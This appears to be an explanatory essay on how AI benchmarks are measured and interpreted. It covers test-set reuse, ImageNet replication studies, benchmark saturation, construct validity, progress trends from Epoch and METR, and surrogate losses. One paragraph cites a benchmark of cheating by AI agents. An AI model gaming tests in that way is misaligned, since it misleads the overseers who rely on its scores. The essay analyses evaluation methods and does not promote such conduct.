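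The trials also have to be independent. If they were 100 requests in 30 wordings each, and all the wordings of a request succeeded or failed together, the bound would rise to about 3%, or 150,000 failures a day. And the calculation assumes that users will make the same sorts of requests as the testers, in the same proportions, but some users will try to make the system fail.

### Using one test set many times

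*BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of cheating by AI agents, distinguishes three ways that test data can influence a model. Samples from a common source, such as two scans of one patient, may be split between the training and test data. Test cases may be near-copies of training cases. Or developers may repeatedly check their models against the same test set and let the scores guide what they do next, so that information from the test set gets into the model even though nobody trains on that set.

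The effect can be strong even for someone who knows nothing about the subject. If they submit 100 sets of random answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, each set will score close to 50%, and the best will score about 54%. They can do better by reversing every set that scored below 50% and then taking a majority vote of all 100. Each set in the vote now does slightly better than chance on this test, and these small advantages add up to a score of about 60%. With 500 sets the score would be about 71%, but the vote would still get only about 50% on new questions.

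Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated something closer to ordinary practice. They generated 20,000 data points, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, and set half aside as a test set. The simulated analyst chose features that correlated with the label in the training data and kept only those whose correlation had the same sign in the test data. With 500 features, the resulting classifier scored over 63% on the test set, although no classifier could have an expected accuracy above 50%. The standard error for 10,000 cases is half a percentage point, so the usual error bars would not have revealed the problem.

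The error that reusing a test set can cause depends on whether models are chosen using earlier scores. *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by the same researchers, explains that if an analyst fixes all the questions to ask of the data in advance, the amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions. If each question may depend on previous answers, and the analyst sees exact scores, it can grow in proportion to the number of questions. In *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) express this as the possible error after testing k models on n cases. It is of the order of √(log k / n) for models chosen in advance and can reach √(k / n) otherwise. For 1,000 models and 50,000 cases, these are about 1 and 14 percentage points.

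Dwork and colleagues propose limiting what the analyst learns. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's scores on the training and test data. It returns the training score if the two are close, and otherwise returns the test score with random noise added. In the same simulation, this prevented the false result.

### Why the damage was smaller than feared

Few benchmarks use any such protection, and researchers have reused the popular ones for years. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues looked for overfitting caused by test-set reuse in 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Competitors see their scores on one part of the test set throughout the competition, but their scores on a second part, hidden until the end, decide the winner. The gap between the two scores indicates how far competitors have adapted to the part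 whose scores they could see.

The gap was usually less than one percentage point. The analysis found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so the effect was small but probably real. The clearest exceptions had unusual test sets. One had only 90 public cases, another had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people, and a third had public and private parts that came from different distributions.

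Mania and colleagues offer one explanation for the small effect. They studied 66 models for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. If the models had made their mistakes independently, an average pair would have agreed in being right or wrong on 62% of the images, but the actual figure was 85%. Models this similar also have similar luck on a given test set, so testing many of them offers fewer chances for a misleading score than testing as many unrelated ones. Researchers' habits may also help, since they learn little from most scores if they pay attention only to models that beat the previous record. Mania and colleagues expect the full explanation to combine several such factors.

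### A second ImageNet test

Kaggle's two parts come from one random split, so they can't show how a score would change if someone collected the data again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They collected new photographs from Flickr, the website that ImageNet had used, and had online workers check the labels under similar instructions. They then tested existing models on 10,000 of the new images.

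Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 points in most cases. The best model on the original test fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The order of the models hardly changed, however, and a simple formula predicted the new scores well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues divided the difference between the two errors into three parts:

R̂_old − R̂_new = (R̂_old − R_old) + (R_old − R_new) + (R_new − R̂_new)

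The last part is sampling error on the new test, which is almost certainly within two points with 10,000 images. The first part is the effect of adapting models to the old test set. If this were the main cause, later models should have lost more, since their developers had longer to adapt them, but they lost slightly less. Each point gained on the old test brought 1.11 points on the new one. Adaptation could still have caused an equal loss for every model, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge, but the most likely explanation is the middle part, a difference between the two distributions.

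They could show how sensitive the scores were to such a difference. For each image they had recorded the share of workers who agreed that it matched its label, and they used this share to build three test sets from the same pool of photographs.

| How they chose the images | Average agreement | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 |
| At least 70% agreement | 85% | −3.2 |
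| Highest agreement | 93% | +2.1 |

All the images were correctly labelled photographs from one source, yet the average score varied by about 14 points.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argue that the new images did not match the originals as intended, because Recht and colleagues estimated agreement from only about ten workers per image. They compare this to flipping each coin in a mixture of fair and two-headed coins ten times. A few fair coins will come up heads every time and look two-headed. In the same way, some mediocre Flickr photographs got high agreement by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained, give or take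 1.5. Most of the drop therefore arose because the new images were harder than Recht and colleagues had thought.

### Whether rankings hold

In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes from such results that rankings are "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks. He cites a more demanding test called ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images that resembles ImageNet only in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, they got the same ranking as on ImageNet.

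Recht and colleagues suggest how scores could change so much while the order stays the same. Suppose each model has a single level of skill, s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Under their assumptions, a model's expected accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a standard bell curve up to a given point. Harder images raise μ and lower every score, but the model with the higher s always has the higher accuracy.

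The order can change when models have more than one kind of skill. Suppose model A gets 90% of algebra problems and 60% of geometry problems right, while model B gets 80% of both. On a test that is four-fifths algebra, A scores 84% and B scores 80%. If only two-fifths of the test is algebra, A scores 72% and B still scores 80%. Hardt's claim is therefore partly that the better models were better at nearly everything the tests contained.

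A ranking is also easier to preserve when the gaps between models are large. Accuracies in Recht and colleagues' study ranged from 21% to 83% on the original test, but the top models were much closer together, and their order changed on the new test. The model in first place fell to third, and the one in fourth, which had been only 0.4 points behind it, rose to first. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) corrected ImageNet's labels and similarly found that original accuracy predicted corrected accuracy well for the weaker half of the models but less well for the best.

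Hardt limits the claim for language models. Researchers trained ImageNet models on the same data, whereas developers train language models on different data, some of which resembles the test more closely. A weaker model may therefore rank higher because its training prepared it better for the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared rankings on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA, and found that they differed substantially. After every model was given training to prepare it for the task, the two rankings agreed much better. This supports Hardt's view that unequal preparation distorts rankings, but it also means that the usual rankings, which compare models as released, are less reliable.

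His other reservation concerns leaderboards that combine many tasks. Suppose a leaderboard averages each model's rank over three tasks, and A beats B on the first two while B beats A on the third. A leads with an average rank of 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now two weaker models join. They come last on the first two tasks but finish between B and A on the third, which drops A to fourth. A's average becomes 2.0, and B takes the lead although neither A nor B has changed.

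Koyejo compares a benchmark to a bad thermometer that can still be a good compass, meaning that its scores can be inaccurate even when it ranks models correctly. Koyejo thinks Recht and colleagues' result shows that this is possible, not that it is a general law. That seems right, because the evidence for stable rankings is strong for image models with the same training data and clear gaps between them, but for language models someone has to check whether rankings are stable on each benchmark. Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't help someone who needs to know how often the best model fails.

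### Benchmarks that no longer separate the best models

Rankings matter most among the leading models, because people choose between them, but many benchmarks no longer distinguish these models reliably. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark *saturated* when its top models' scores are too close to tell apart and are near the highest level that seems attainable. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 language model benchmarks they examined.

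Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

S = exp(−(gap / standard error)²)

The saturation index is close to 1 when the gap between the first and fifth models' scores is small compared with the noise, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high. To keep a few enormous benchmarks from dominating the results, the standard error formula uses the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself. A benchmark with 10,000 questions therefore counts as if it had 100. If its first model scores 95% and its fifth 93%, the index is 0.70, which is high. With all 10,000 questions in the formula, the gap would be about six standard errors and the index practically zero.

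The figure of 29 therefore depends heavily on this choice. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, though the order from least to most saturated remained similar. The choice also affects one of their main findings, that larger benchmarks are less saturated, because having more questions automatically lowers the index.

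Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, at 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping test data private made no visible difference, but only four benchmarks were private, so the study could hardly have detected one.

Telling the leading models apart takes a lot of data when their scores are very close. If two models score 95% and 95.5% and disagree on 3% of the questions, a test needs about 9,400 questions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Harder questions may reduce the number needed, since they can widen the gap.

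Saturation can also reflect real progress, as with MNIST, which became saturated because models learned to read the digits. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of programming tasks, levelled off partly because some of its checks were faulty. Akhtar and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that many of the tasks models often failed had checks that rejected working programs.

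## From performance on a test to a claim about a capability

Even an exact figure for a model's expected performance covers only cases like those in the test. People usually draw a wider conclusion, for example that a model can reason because it solves school mathematics problems. Psychologists call reasoning a *construct*, a property that a score should reflect but that nobody can observe directly. *Validity* is how well evidence and argument support a particular conclusion drawn from a score.

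### How scores and constructs come apart

A test can leave out part of the construct. If a reasoning test contains only number sequences, a model could get full marks and still plan poorly. A test can also depend on skills outside the construct. Suppose a mathematics benchmark accepts answers only in a strict format. Model A solves 90% of the problems and formats 80% of its answers correctly, while model B solves 80% and formats 98% correctly. If the two skills are independent, A scores 72% and B scores about 78%, although A is better at mathematics. Adding more questions wouldn't correct the ranking, because A's expected score is lower than B's.

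GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, shows how easily a conclusion can go beyond what a test supports. Its creators called the problems useful for probing informal reasoning, but they also wrote that the difficulty comes partly from reading comprehension. The problems require arithmetic too, so they gave their model a calculator. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) judges GSM8K generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but argues that its creators should have discussed the inference from that performance to logical reasoning.

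This worked example comes from a review in which 29 experts examined 445 language model benchmarks presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| What the benchmark's creators did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks for something similar | 35.2% |
| Used statistical tests or error estimates to compare models | 16.0% |

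Almost half of the definitions (47.8%) were of disputed concepts, such as harmlessness. Many creators also used whatever questions were readily available, 12.3% exclusively and another 27.0% in part. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with the AIME competition. Students take it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

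These percentages are rough. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. And a benchmark may be valid even if its creators never argued that it was, though its users then have to make that argument themselves.

### Three accounts of validity

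The form that argument should take depends on what validity is, and psychologists have disagreed about this for decades. Freiesleben (2026) compares three accounts of validity in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, a web of lawful relations to other constructs and to observable things. Reasoning, for instance, helps with syllogisms and number sequences, tends to accompany a good working memory, and has little to do with emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

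Samuel Messick, in 1989, and later Michael Kane treated validity as a property of the interpretation or use of a score. On this view, anyone who draws a conclusion from a score has to state it, list the assumptions it depends on and give evidence for them. The same mathematics score might justify the conclusion that a model can help with homework but not that a company should let it do its accounting.

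In 2004, Denny Borsboom and his colleagues argued that for a test to be valid, the property it measures must exist, and differences in that property must cause differences in the score. By this standard, a thermometer is valid because heat makes the liquid in it expand, regardless of what anyone concludes from the reading.

Borsboom's account usefully separates measurement from correlation. Children's shoe size correlates with their vocabulary because both increase with age, but shoe size does not measure vocabulary. As Borsboom writes, in a passage quoted by Freiesleben, "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." But it is difficult to say what it would mean for reasoning to exist inside a language model. According to Freiesleben, researchers who study the insides of models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. A strict follower of Borsboom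 could argue that nobody should claim to measure a model's capabilities at all until researchers find mechanisms for broader behaviours. Freiesleben thinks this is too restrictive, because talk of capabilities is useful for describing and predicting what models do.

Messick and Kane's account avoids the problem, because we can ask whether the evidence supports a conclusion without deciding whether reasoning is a real thing inside the model. It also covers decisions and their consequences, which are often why people wanted the score. Freiesleben mainly objects that the account gives little help in working out what reasoning means, and he points out that Kane himself thought theoretical constructs usually need a network. The objection is weaker for a construct like accuracy in weather forecasting, whose meaning is already fairly clear.

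Freiesleben therefore favours Cronbach and Meehl, and he describes how a researcher would apply their account to reasoning:

1. The researcher adopts a network. He suggests starting with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which places narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory above them, and a general factor at the top.
2. For each narrow task, the researcher builds a benchmark and checks that its questions represent the task, that it agrees with other benchmarks for the same task, and that it predicts whatever real outcome people want to use it for.
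3. The researcher combines the task scores into a reasoning score for each model, then checks that this score is correlated with working memory and not with emotional intelligence.
4. If the correlations are wrong, the researcher revises the benchmarks or the network.

He also argues that networks for models could be much richer than those for people, because running another benchmark on the same model is simple, whereas psychologists can't easily make the same people sit hundreds of tests.

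The fourth step is the weak point. Some studies suggest that language models can do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Either the tests are faulty or the human theory doesn't fit language models, another case of underdetermination. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. But researchers who may revise either side after every mismatch can make almost any results fit. Agreement with the network is good evidence only if they fixed its predictions before seeing the scores.

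### Looking for capabilities in a table of scores

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis by Kearns (2026), recounts an attempt to fit something like the human theory to language models. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the benchmark results of 591 models into human-like abilities but could not get an acceptable fit. They found instead that a single factor common to every test accounted for 65.6% of the variation, and they named it "Artificial General Ability".

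Kearns suspected that this factor was mostly model size. Larger models do better at nearly everything, so size might produce correlations between unrelated skills, as age does between shoe size and vocabulary. The thesis therefore proposes a *structured capabilities model*, which combines two relations:

capability = coefficient × log(number of parameters) + remainder

score = sum of (weight × capability) + error

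The weights express how much each task draws on each capability. The error term accounts for quirks of individual benchmarks, such as confusing instructions. Kearns transformed the scores first, because accuracy tends to rise from chance towards 100% along an S-shaped curve as models grow.

The data came from 4,395 openly available models and 19 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult questions on subjects from logic to sarcasm. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and fell to 0.48 once Kearns adjusted for model size. Size therefore explains part of the tendency of models that do well on one task to do well on others, but much of it remains.

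An ordinary factor model produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the structured model, three factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They seemed to correspond to simple listing and parsing, a feel for meaning, and keeping track of things over several steps. Kearns concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. But the thesis also includes a version that transforms the scores and leaves size out, and its three main factors account for 41%, 37% and 14%. Transforming the scores was therefore enough to break up the dominant factor, and adding size hardly changed the result.

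Other comparisons are mixed. Adding size to the transformed version improved two indices that weigh a model's likelihood against its complexity (AIC, where lower is better, fell from 222,038 to 218,743), but slightly worsened all the measures of how closely the model reproduces the observed correlations.

Kearns also compared the structured model's predictions with those of observational scaling laws, a method that extracts capabilities from scores without allowing for error. For each task in turn, both methods estimated capabilities from the other 18 tasks and then used the weaker 80% of results on the remaining task to predict the top 20%. The structured model's average squared error was 1.156, against 1.473 for observational scaling laws and 3.561 for size alone. It did better than observational scaling laws on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference was far from statistically significant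 (p = 0.637) in a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Pairing the errors by task gives a p-value of about 0.18, still not significant, and a single task contributes 70% of the improvement.

The thesis makes a good case for taking size into account, but it doesn't establish that the three factors are capabilities. Kearns acknowledges that the data can't show that anything causes the scores, so Borsboom's condition still isn't met. Kearns also disagrees with Freiesleben about where to begin, arguing that imposing a theory of human abilities on language models would distort it.

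### Measurement plus assumptions implies inference

Freiesleben himself uses Messick and Kane's approach in his work with Zezulka. Freiesleben and Zezulka regard the accounts as complementary, with Borsboom's describing what validity is and Kane's describing how to establish it. They summarise the use of benchmarks in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

M(F) stands for the measurements of a set of models F, A for additional assumptions, and I for the inferred conclusion, which the measurements and assumptions together imply.

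Researchers apply the formula in four steps. They state exactly what they want to infer, specify conditions that would make the inference valid, gather evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. They may have to repeat these steps with the narrower inference. To make the second step easier, Freiesleben and Zezulka break ambitious conclusions into five smaller inferences.

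| Inference | From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | Score on the test set | Expected score on similar cases | Test data independent of the model, randomly drawn and plentiful |
| Extrapolation | Expected score on one benchmark | Scores on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold across datasets, problems and metrics |
| Conceptualisation | Scores across benchmarks | Performance on the task in general | Benchmarks capture the task, its categories and what counts as success |
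| Predictability | Best score of many models | Best score that any model could get | Varied models, enough data, all relevant factors measured |
| Decision | Performance on the task | A course of action | Decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair to different groups and does no wider harm |

Kane compared such inferences to the spans of a bridge, where one collapse closes the whole bridge. Risk also accumulates across inferences that are each likely to hold. If a conclusion needs all five inferences, and each independently has a 90% chance of holding, the whole argument has only a 59% chance of holding.

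### Did ImageNet measure progress in image classification?

Freiesleben and Zezulka first apply the procedure to ImageNet. Between 2010 and 2015 the best error rate fell from 28.2% to 3.57%, and many people took this as progress in image classification generally. That conclusion requires generalisation, extrapolation and conceptualisation.

Generalisation is well supported, although years of reusing the same test sets leave some doubt. Extrapolation is weak for scores, since Recht and colleagues found that they drop sharply even on data collected to imitate ImageNet. It is better supported for rankings, which usually hold when the dataset or metric changes.

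Conceptualisation depends on whether the benchmark captures what it means to classify images. ImageNet's creators tried to include varied poses, sizes and lighting. But they also added 90 breeds of dog to make the task harder, and they gave every image a single label, although about 20% have more than one plausible label. The official metric compensated for this by allowing five guesses. A model gets full credit if one guess is the right breed of dog, even if the other four are absurd, but no credit for five sensible descriptions of a dog in a street if the official label is a different breed. By 2020, according to *Are we done with ImageNet?*, several models matched a corrected set of labels better than ImageNet's original labels did. A higher score on the original labels might therefore partly reflect learning their mistakes.

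Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet's rankings give decent evidence about which models are better at classifying images, but that its error rates don't show how well the models do this in general.

### A dataset designed to be different

The narrower conclusion still needs evidence from datasets unlike ImageNet. Earlier tests had mostly reused its categories, its image source or models already trained on it, any of which might have kept the rankings stable. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tried to remove all of these similarities at once in *ImageNot*, which Hardt cites in support of rankings.

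Salaudeen and Hardt kept ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories and 1,000 images in each, and changed nearly everything else. For the categories, they picked arbitrary nouns that did not overlap with ImageNet's. The images came from LAION-5B, which contains more than five billion captioned pictures from the web. A language model that had never been trained on ImageNet compared each caption with the dictionary definition of the category, and they kept the closest matches without anyone looking at the pictures to label them. The resulting dataset contained a good deal of noise. They then trained nine well-known architectures (designs for neural networks) from scratch on it. They adjusted the same few settings for each architecture, because designs tuned for ImageNet did not train well on the new data, and gave each the same amount of computation.

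The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and their relative gains were almost identical, although accuracy was much lower, at roughly 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. On both datasets, the best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet, the oldest of the nine. Salaudeen and Hardt infer that researchers working on a quite different dataset could have discovered the same improvements. They limit this inference to benchmarks used to advance research, and warn against applying it to benchmarks used to measure what a model can do.

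Other evidence suggests that higher accuracy on ImageNet brings little improvement on some practical tasks. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) took 19 models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on six practical tasks, such as detecting eye disease and identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras. Among models with over 70% accuracy on ImageNet, a ten-point increase in that accuracy was associated with a gain of about 2.9 points on a task with images of human proteins, 1.1 points on the animal photographs, and half a point or less on the other four tasks.

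Fang and colleagues found that models could still improve on the eye disease task, but progress on ImageNet did not improve them. Newer architectures didn't help, while altering the training images and adding more did, and the winning entry in a public competition had done better still. So the task was not simply so easy that even a mediocre model would get nearly everything right. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) reports an even sharper contrast among 500 randomly chosen architectures trained from scratch. Those that did well on ImageNet also did well on a dataset of insects, but tended to do badly on a dataset called Powerline.

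The results are compatible because they concern different kinds of images. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in its categories and labels, but both consist of pictures from the web. Fang and colleagues chose images collected for practical purposes, and they suggest that ImageNet accuracy may be a better guide to other web images than to these. The nine architectures in ImageNot were also landmark designs with large gaps in accuracy between them, which makes their order easier to reproduce. The evidence thus supports the ranking of major designs on web photographs, but the models would need to be tested again on medical scans or satellite images.

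### Are life outcomes unpredictable?

While high scores on ImageNet tempted people to conclude too much about success, Freiesleben and Zezulka's other case, the 2017 Fragile Families Challenge, concerns failure. The challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, whether the household had suffered material hardship, and whether a parent had been laid off.

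The organisers scored each model by comparing its squared errors with those of someone who predicts the average for everybody:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors from predicting the average)

Perfect predictions score 1, and a score of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average. The best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.19 means the typical error was only 10% smaller than it would be from predicting the average (√0.81 = 0.90). These uniformly poor results led researchers to ask whether life outcomes are fundamentally unpredictable.

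A success is easier to interpret here than a failure. One accurate model would have been enough to prove that prediction is possible. Concluding from 160 poor models that it is impossible requires ruling out anything else that could have held them back. Every model would also have done badly if the survey had missed what matters in people's lives, so the scores alone give little reason to prefer one explanation over the other.

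The early steps of the inference are fairly secure. The organisers tested the models on data that nobody outside their team had seen. Which model came first was partly luck, since the winner for school grades changed in more than half of the simulated repetitions of the test. But the ranking hardly matters when all the models did poorly. Studies of other outcomes, such as unemployment and reoffending, have also found low predictability. One exception is a study of people in their forties, which predicted hourly wages with a score of 0.53. Fifteen may be an unusually unsettled age, and the families were also poorer than average, with less stable lives.

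The inference fails at the predictability step. The 160 entries covered the methods of the time, but the survey had 12,942 variables for only 4,242 families, or about three variables per family. With so little data, a good method may not find the patterns that exist. Other researchers later interviewed 40 of the families, concentrating on children whose grades the models had got wrong, and found that the survey had missed important facts. One girl had done better than predicted because she had strong support from people outside her immediate family, which no question had covered. Some other errors came from events after the survey, which no questionnaire could have recorded.

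Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that predictions from the data usually available will very probably be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups. This is much weaker than a claim about how predictable lives are in general, but it is still useful to a government considering whether to use algorithms to decide which families get help.

### Is AI progress linear or exponential?

Claims about the pace of progress need another assumption, about what counts as an equal step. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI compiles from dozens of benchmarks, rises roughly linearly. Epoch reported in September 2026 that it had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes a *time horizon*, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*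 (November 2026), METR reported that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year.

Epoch's index solves the problem that few models take the same benchmarks. It gives each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and it assumes that

score of m on b = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Epoch then finds the values that together best reproduce all the known scores. The curve σ determines which gains in score count as equal. With a slope of 1, gains on a benchmark from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88%, and from 88% to 95% each correspond to one unit of capability.

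METR starts with a clock. Skilled people do the tasks, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a similar curve to each model's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is a slope, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If β is 0.7 per doubling of t, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 67% of half-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

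The two formulas are nearly the same. Epoch could replace C with a new quantity S = e^C, and D with T = e^D, and its formula would become

score = S^α / (S^α + T^α)

This predicts the same scores, so no benchmark result could be evidence for one version over the other. But if C rises by a fixed amount each year, S is multiplied by a fixed factor each year, so Epoch's straight line would become an exponential curve if S were plotted instead. Likewise, METR's exponential becomes a straight line if you plot the logarithm of the horizon. The shapes differ because the organisations plot different quantities, so the difference doesn't mean that they disagree about how fast AI is improving.

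METR's scale does have an advantage over Epoch's, because hours exist independently of the formula and Epoch's units do not. The exponential growth of horizons in hours is a real finding about the length of tasks that models can do, but it doesn't follow that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable. METR estimated horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. That update added 426 minutes, more than all earlier progress combined, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 between a one-minute horizon and Opus 4.5.

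The hours also depend on who does the tasks. On work taken from METR's own code, its engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders. If experts were ten times as fast at everything, all horizons would shrink to a tenth and the doubling time would stay the same. But if their advantage grew with the length of the task, so that their time was proportional to the square root of the outsiders' time, a horizon would have to quadruple in outsiders' time to double in experts' time. The doubling time would then be 7.2 months instead of 3.6.

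Epoch's intervals between scores depend on the assumption that one S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched, fits every benchmark. Without that assumption, the scores can only rank models from weaker to stronger. Epoch's and METR's measures both show progress speeding up in 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length, but many new benchmarks of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared at about the same time. If these benchmarks separate such models more sharply than older ones did, steady progress could look like an acceleration. METR's mix of short, simple actions and longer projects could have a similar effect, so the agreement between the two measures is weaker evidence of an acceleration than it seems.

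The graph's shape, whether straight or curved, is therefore not a fact about capability in general. The claim that newer models are stronger is well supported, because it depends only on the models' order. Many practical questions don't need a scale of capability. For example, to estimate when models will complete tasks that take a person 160 hours, one can start from the 27 hours that METR reported for the best public models and count 2.6 doublings, which would take a little over nine months if the trend continues. The answer is the same for either shape, though it applies only to tasks like METR's.

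### A compass or a certificate

How much validity a score needs also depends on who will act on it. Koyejo, who compared a benchmark to a bad thermometer that can still be a good compass, draws on a distinction that Michael Scriven made in 1967 for judging educational and social programmes. *Formative* evaluation helps people improve something while they are developing it, and *summative* evaluation judges whether the finished thing is good enough. A benchmark used formatively, as a compass, only has to show which of two versions is better. When it is used summatively, the level of the score has to show whether the system is good enough.

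Interviews that Koyejo cites suggest that practitioners already make this distinction. Those in universities considered public benchmarks suitable for tracking research, but those working on products or policy often found the same benchmarks, and even ones built for their own task, inadequate for real decisions.

The two uses also differ in who is harmed by a mistake. A developer who misreads a measurement used as a compass may waste a training run. If a measurement used as a certificate is wrong, a system that wasn't ready reaches the public, and the people it harms had no part in the measurement. Koyejo thinks trouble usually starts when someone takes a number produced for one use and applies it to the other without new evidence.

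ImageNot suggests that researchers who followed ImageNet's rankings were heading in a useful direction, at least for web photographs. But a clinic that screens for eye disease needs to know how many cases a system will miss among its own patients, and no ranking contains that figure. Fang and colleagues' evidence suggests that ImageNet would also have been little help to the clinic in choosing between recent models. Using a benchmark to guide research requires validation too, and Koyejo warns that training aimed at a benchmark can make it a misleading guide.

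Regulators have the hardest task because they often have to decide on public evidence before anyone uses the system, or else step in after it has done damage. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a small trial first. Certificates exist for medical devices and aircraft, whose uses are narrow and well defined. For AI systems that people can use for almost anything, Koyejo considers a general certificate an unsolved problem, made harder because developers will train their systems to pass whatever threshold a regulator sets.

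## How a measured quantity can steer training

Developers also use measurements to change models. Jason Wei writes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that in the history of deep learning "virtually anything that can be measured can be optimized". To optimize a score with gradient descent, however, developers must also work out how it would change if each parameter changed slightly, and many scores don't provide this information.

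### Losses with a gradient of their own

The simplest case is a measure that varies smoothly with the parameters, like the squared error of the car model. The loss that developers use to train language models on text also varies smoothly. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Backpropagation computes the gradient for billions of parameters at once by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer.

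Most of the measures that people care about are less convenient. Accuracy is one of them.

### A smooth substitute for accuracy

Suppose a classifier computes a number f for each photograph and answers "cat" if f is above zero. For one photograph of a cat, f is −0.3, so the answer is wrong. A small change to the parameters might raise f to −0.29, but the answer would still be wrong and accuracy would stay the same. The gradient of accuracy is therefore zero almost everywhere, except at points where some f is exactly zero, and there the gradient doesn't exist. Frank (2025) explains in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* that this is why common algorithms minimise a different quantity, called a *surrogate* loss.

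A standard surrogate is the logistic loss. Let m equal f if the photograph shows a cat and −f if it doesn't, so that m is positive whenever the answer is right. The loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m))

At m = −0.3 the loss is 0.854 and its slope is −0.574, so gradient descent increases f. The loss for language models extends this to more than two options.

A lower surrogate loss doesn't always mean a higher accuracy. For example, two models might each choose between two possible answers in ten cases, where the loss is −ln of the probability given to the right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 60% in nine cases and 0.1% in the tenth. Model B gives it 90% in seven cases and 40% in three. A is right nine times and B seven times, but A's average loss is 1.15 and B's is 0.35.

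Theorists can prove that some surrogates are *consistent*, meaning that driving the surrogate to its lowest possible value also drives the error rate to its lowest possible value. Frank cites a simple test for convex losses, whose graphs never bend downwards. The loss must have a well-defined, negative slope at m = 0. The logistic loss passes, with a slope of −½.

There are also guarantees for models that haven't reached the minimum. For the logistic loss, a general theorem that Frank quotes implies that

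excess error ≤ √(2 × excess loss)

where "excess" means the amount above the best attainable value. A loss within 0.01 of the best guarantees an error rate within 14 percentage points of the best. To guarantee 1.4 points, the loss has to be within 0.0001. *A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) finds this square-root relation throughout the smooth surrogates that people normally use to train neural networks. These are worst cases, and the guarantee is much stronger for data in which no case is close to a toss-up.

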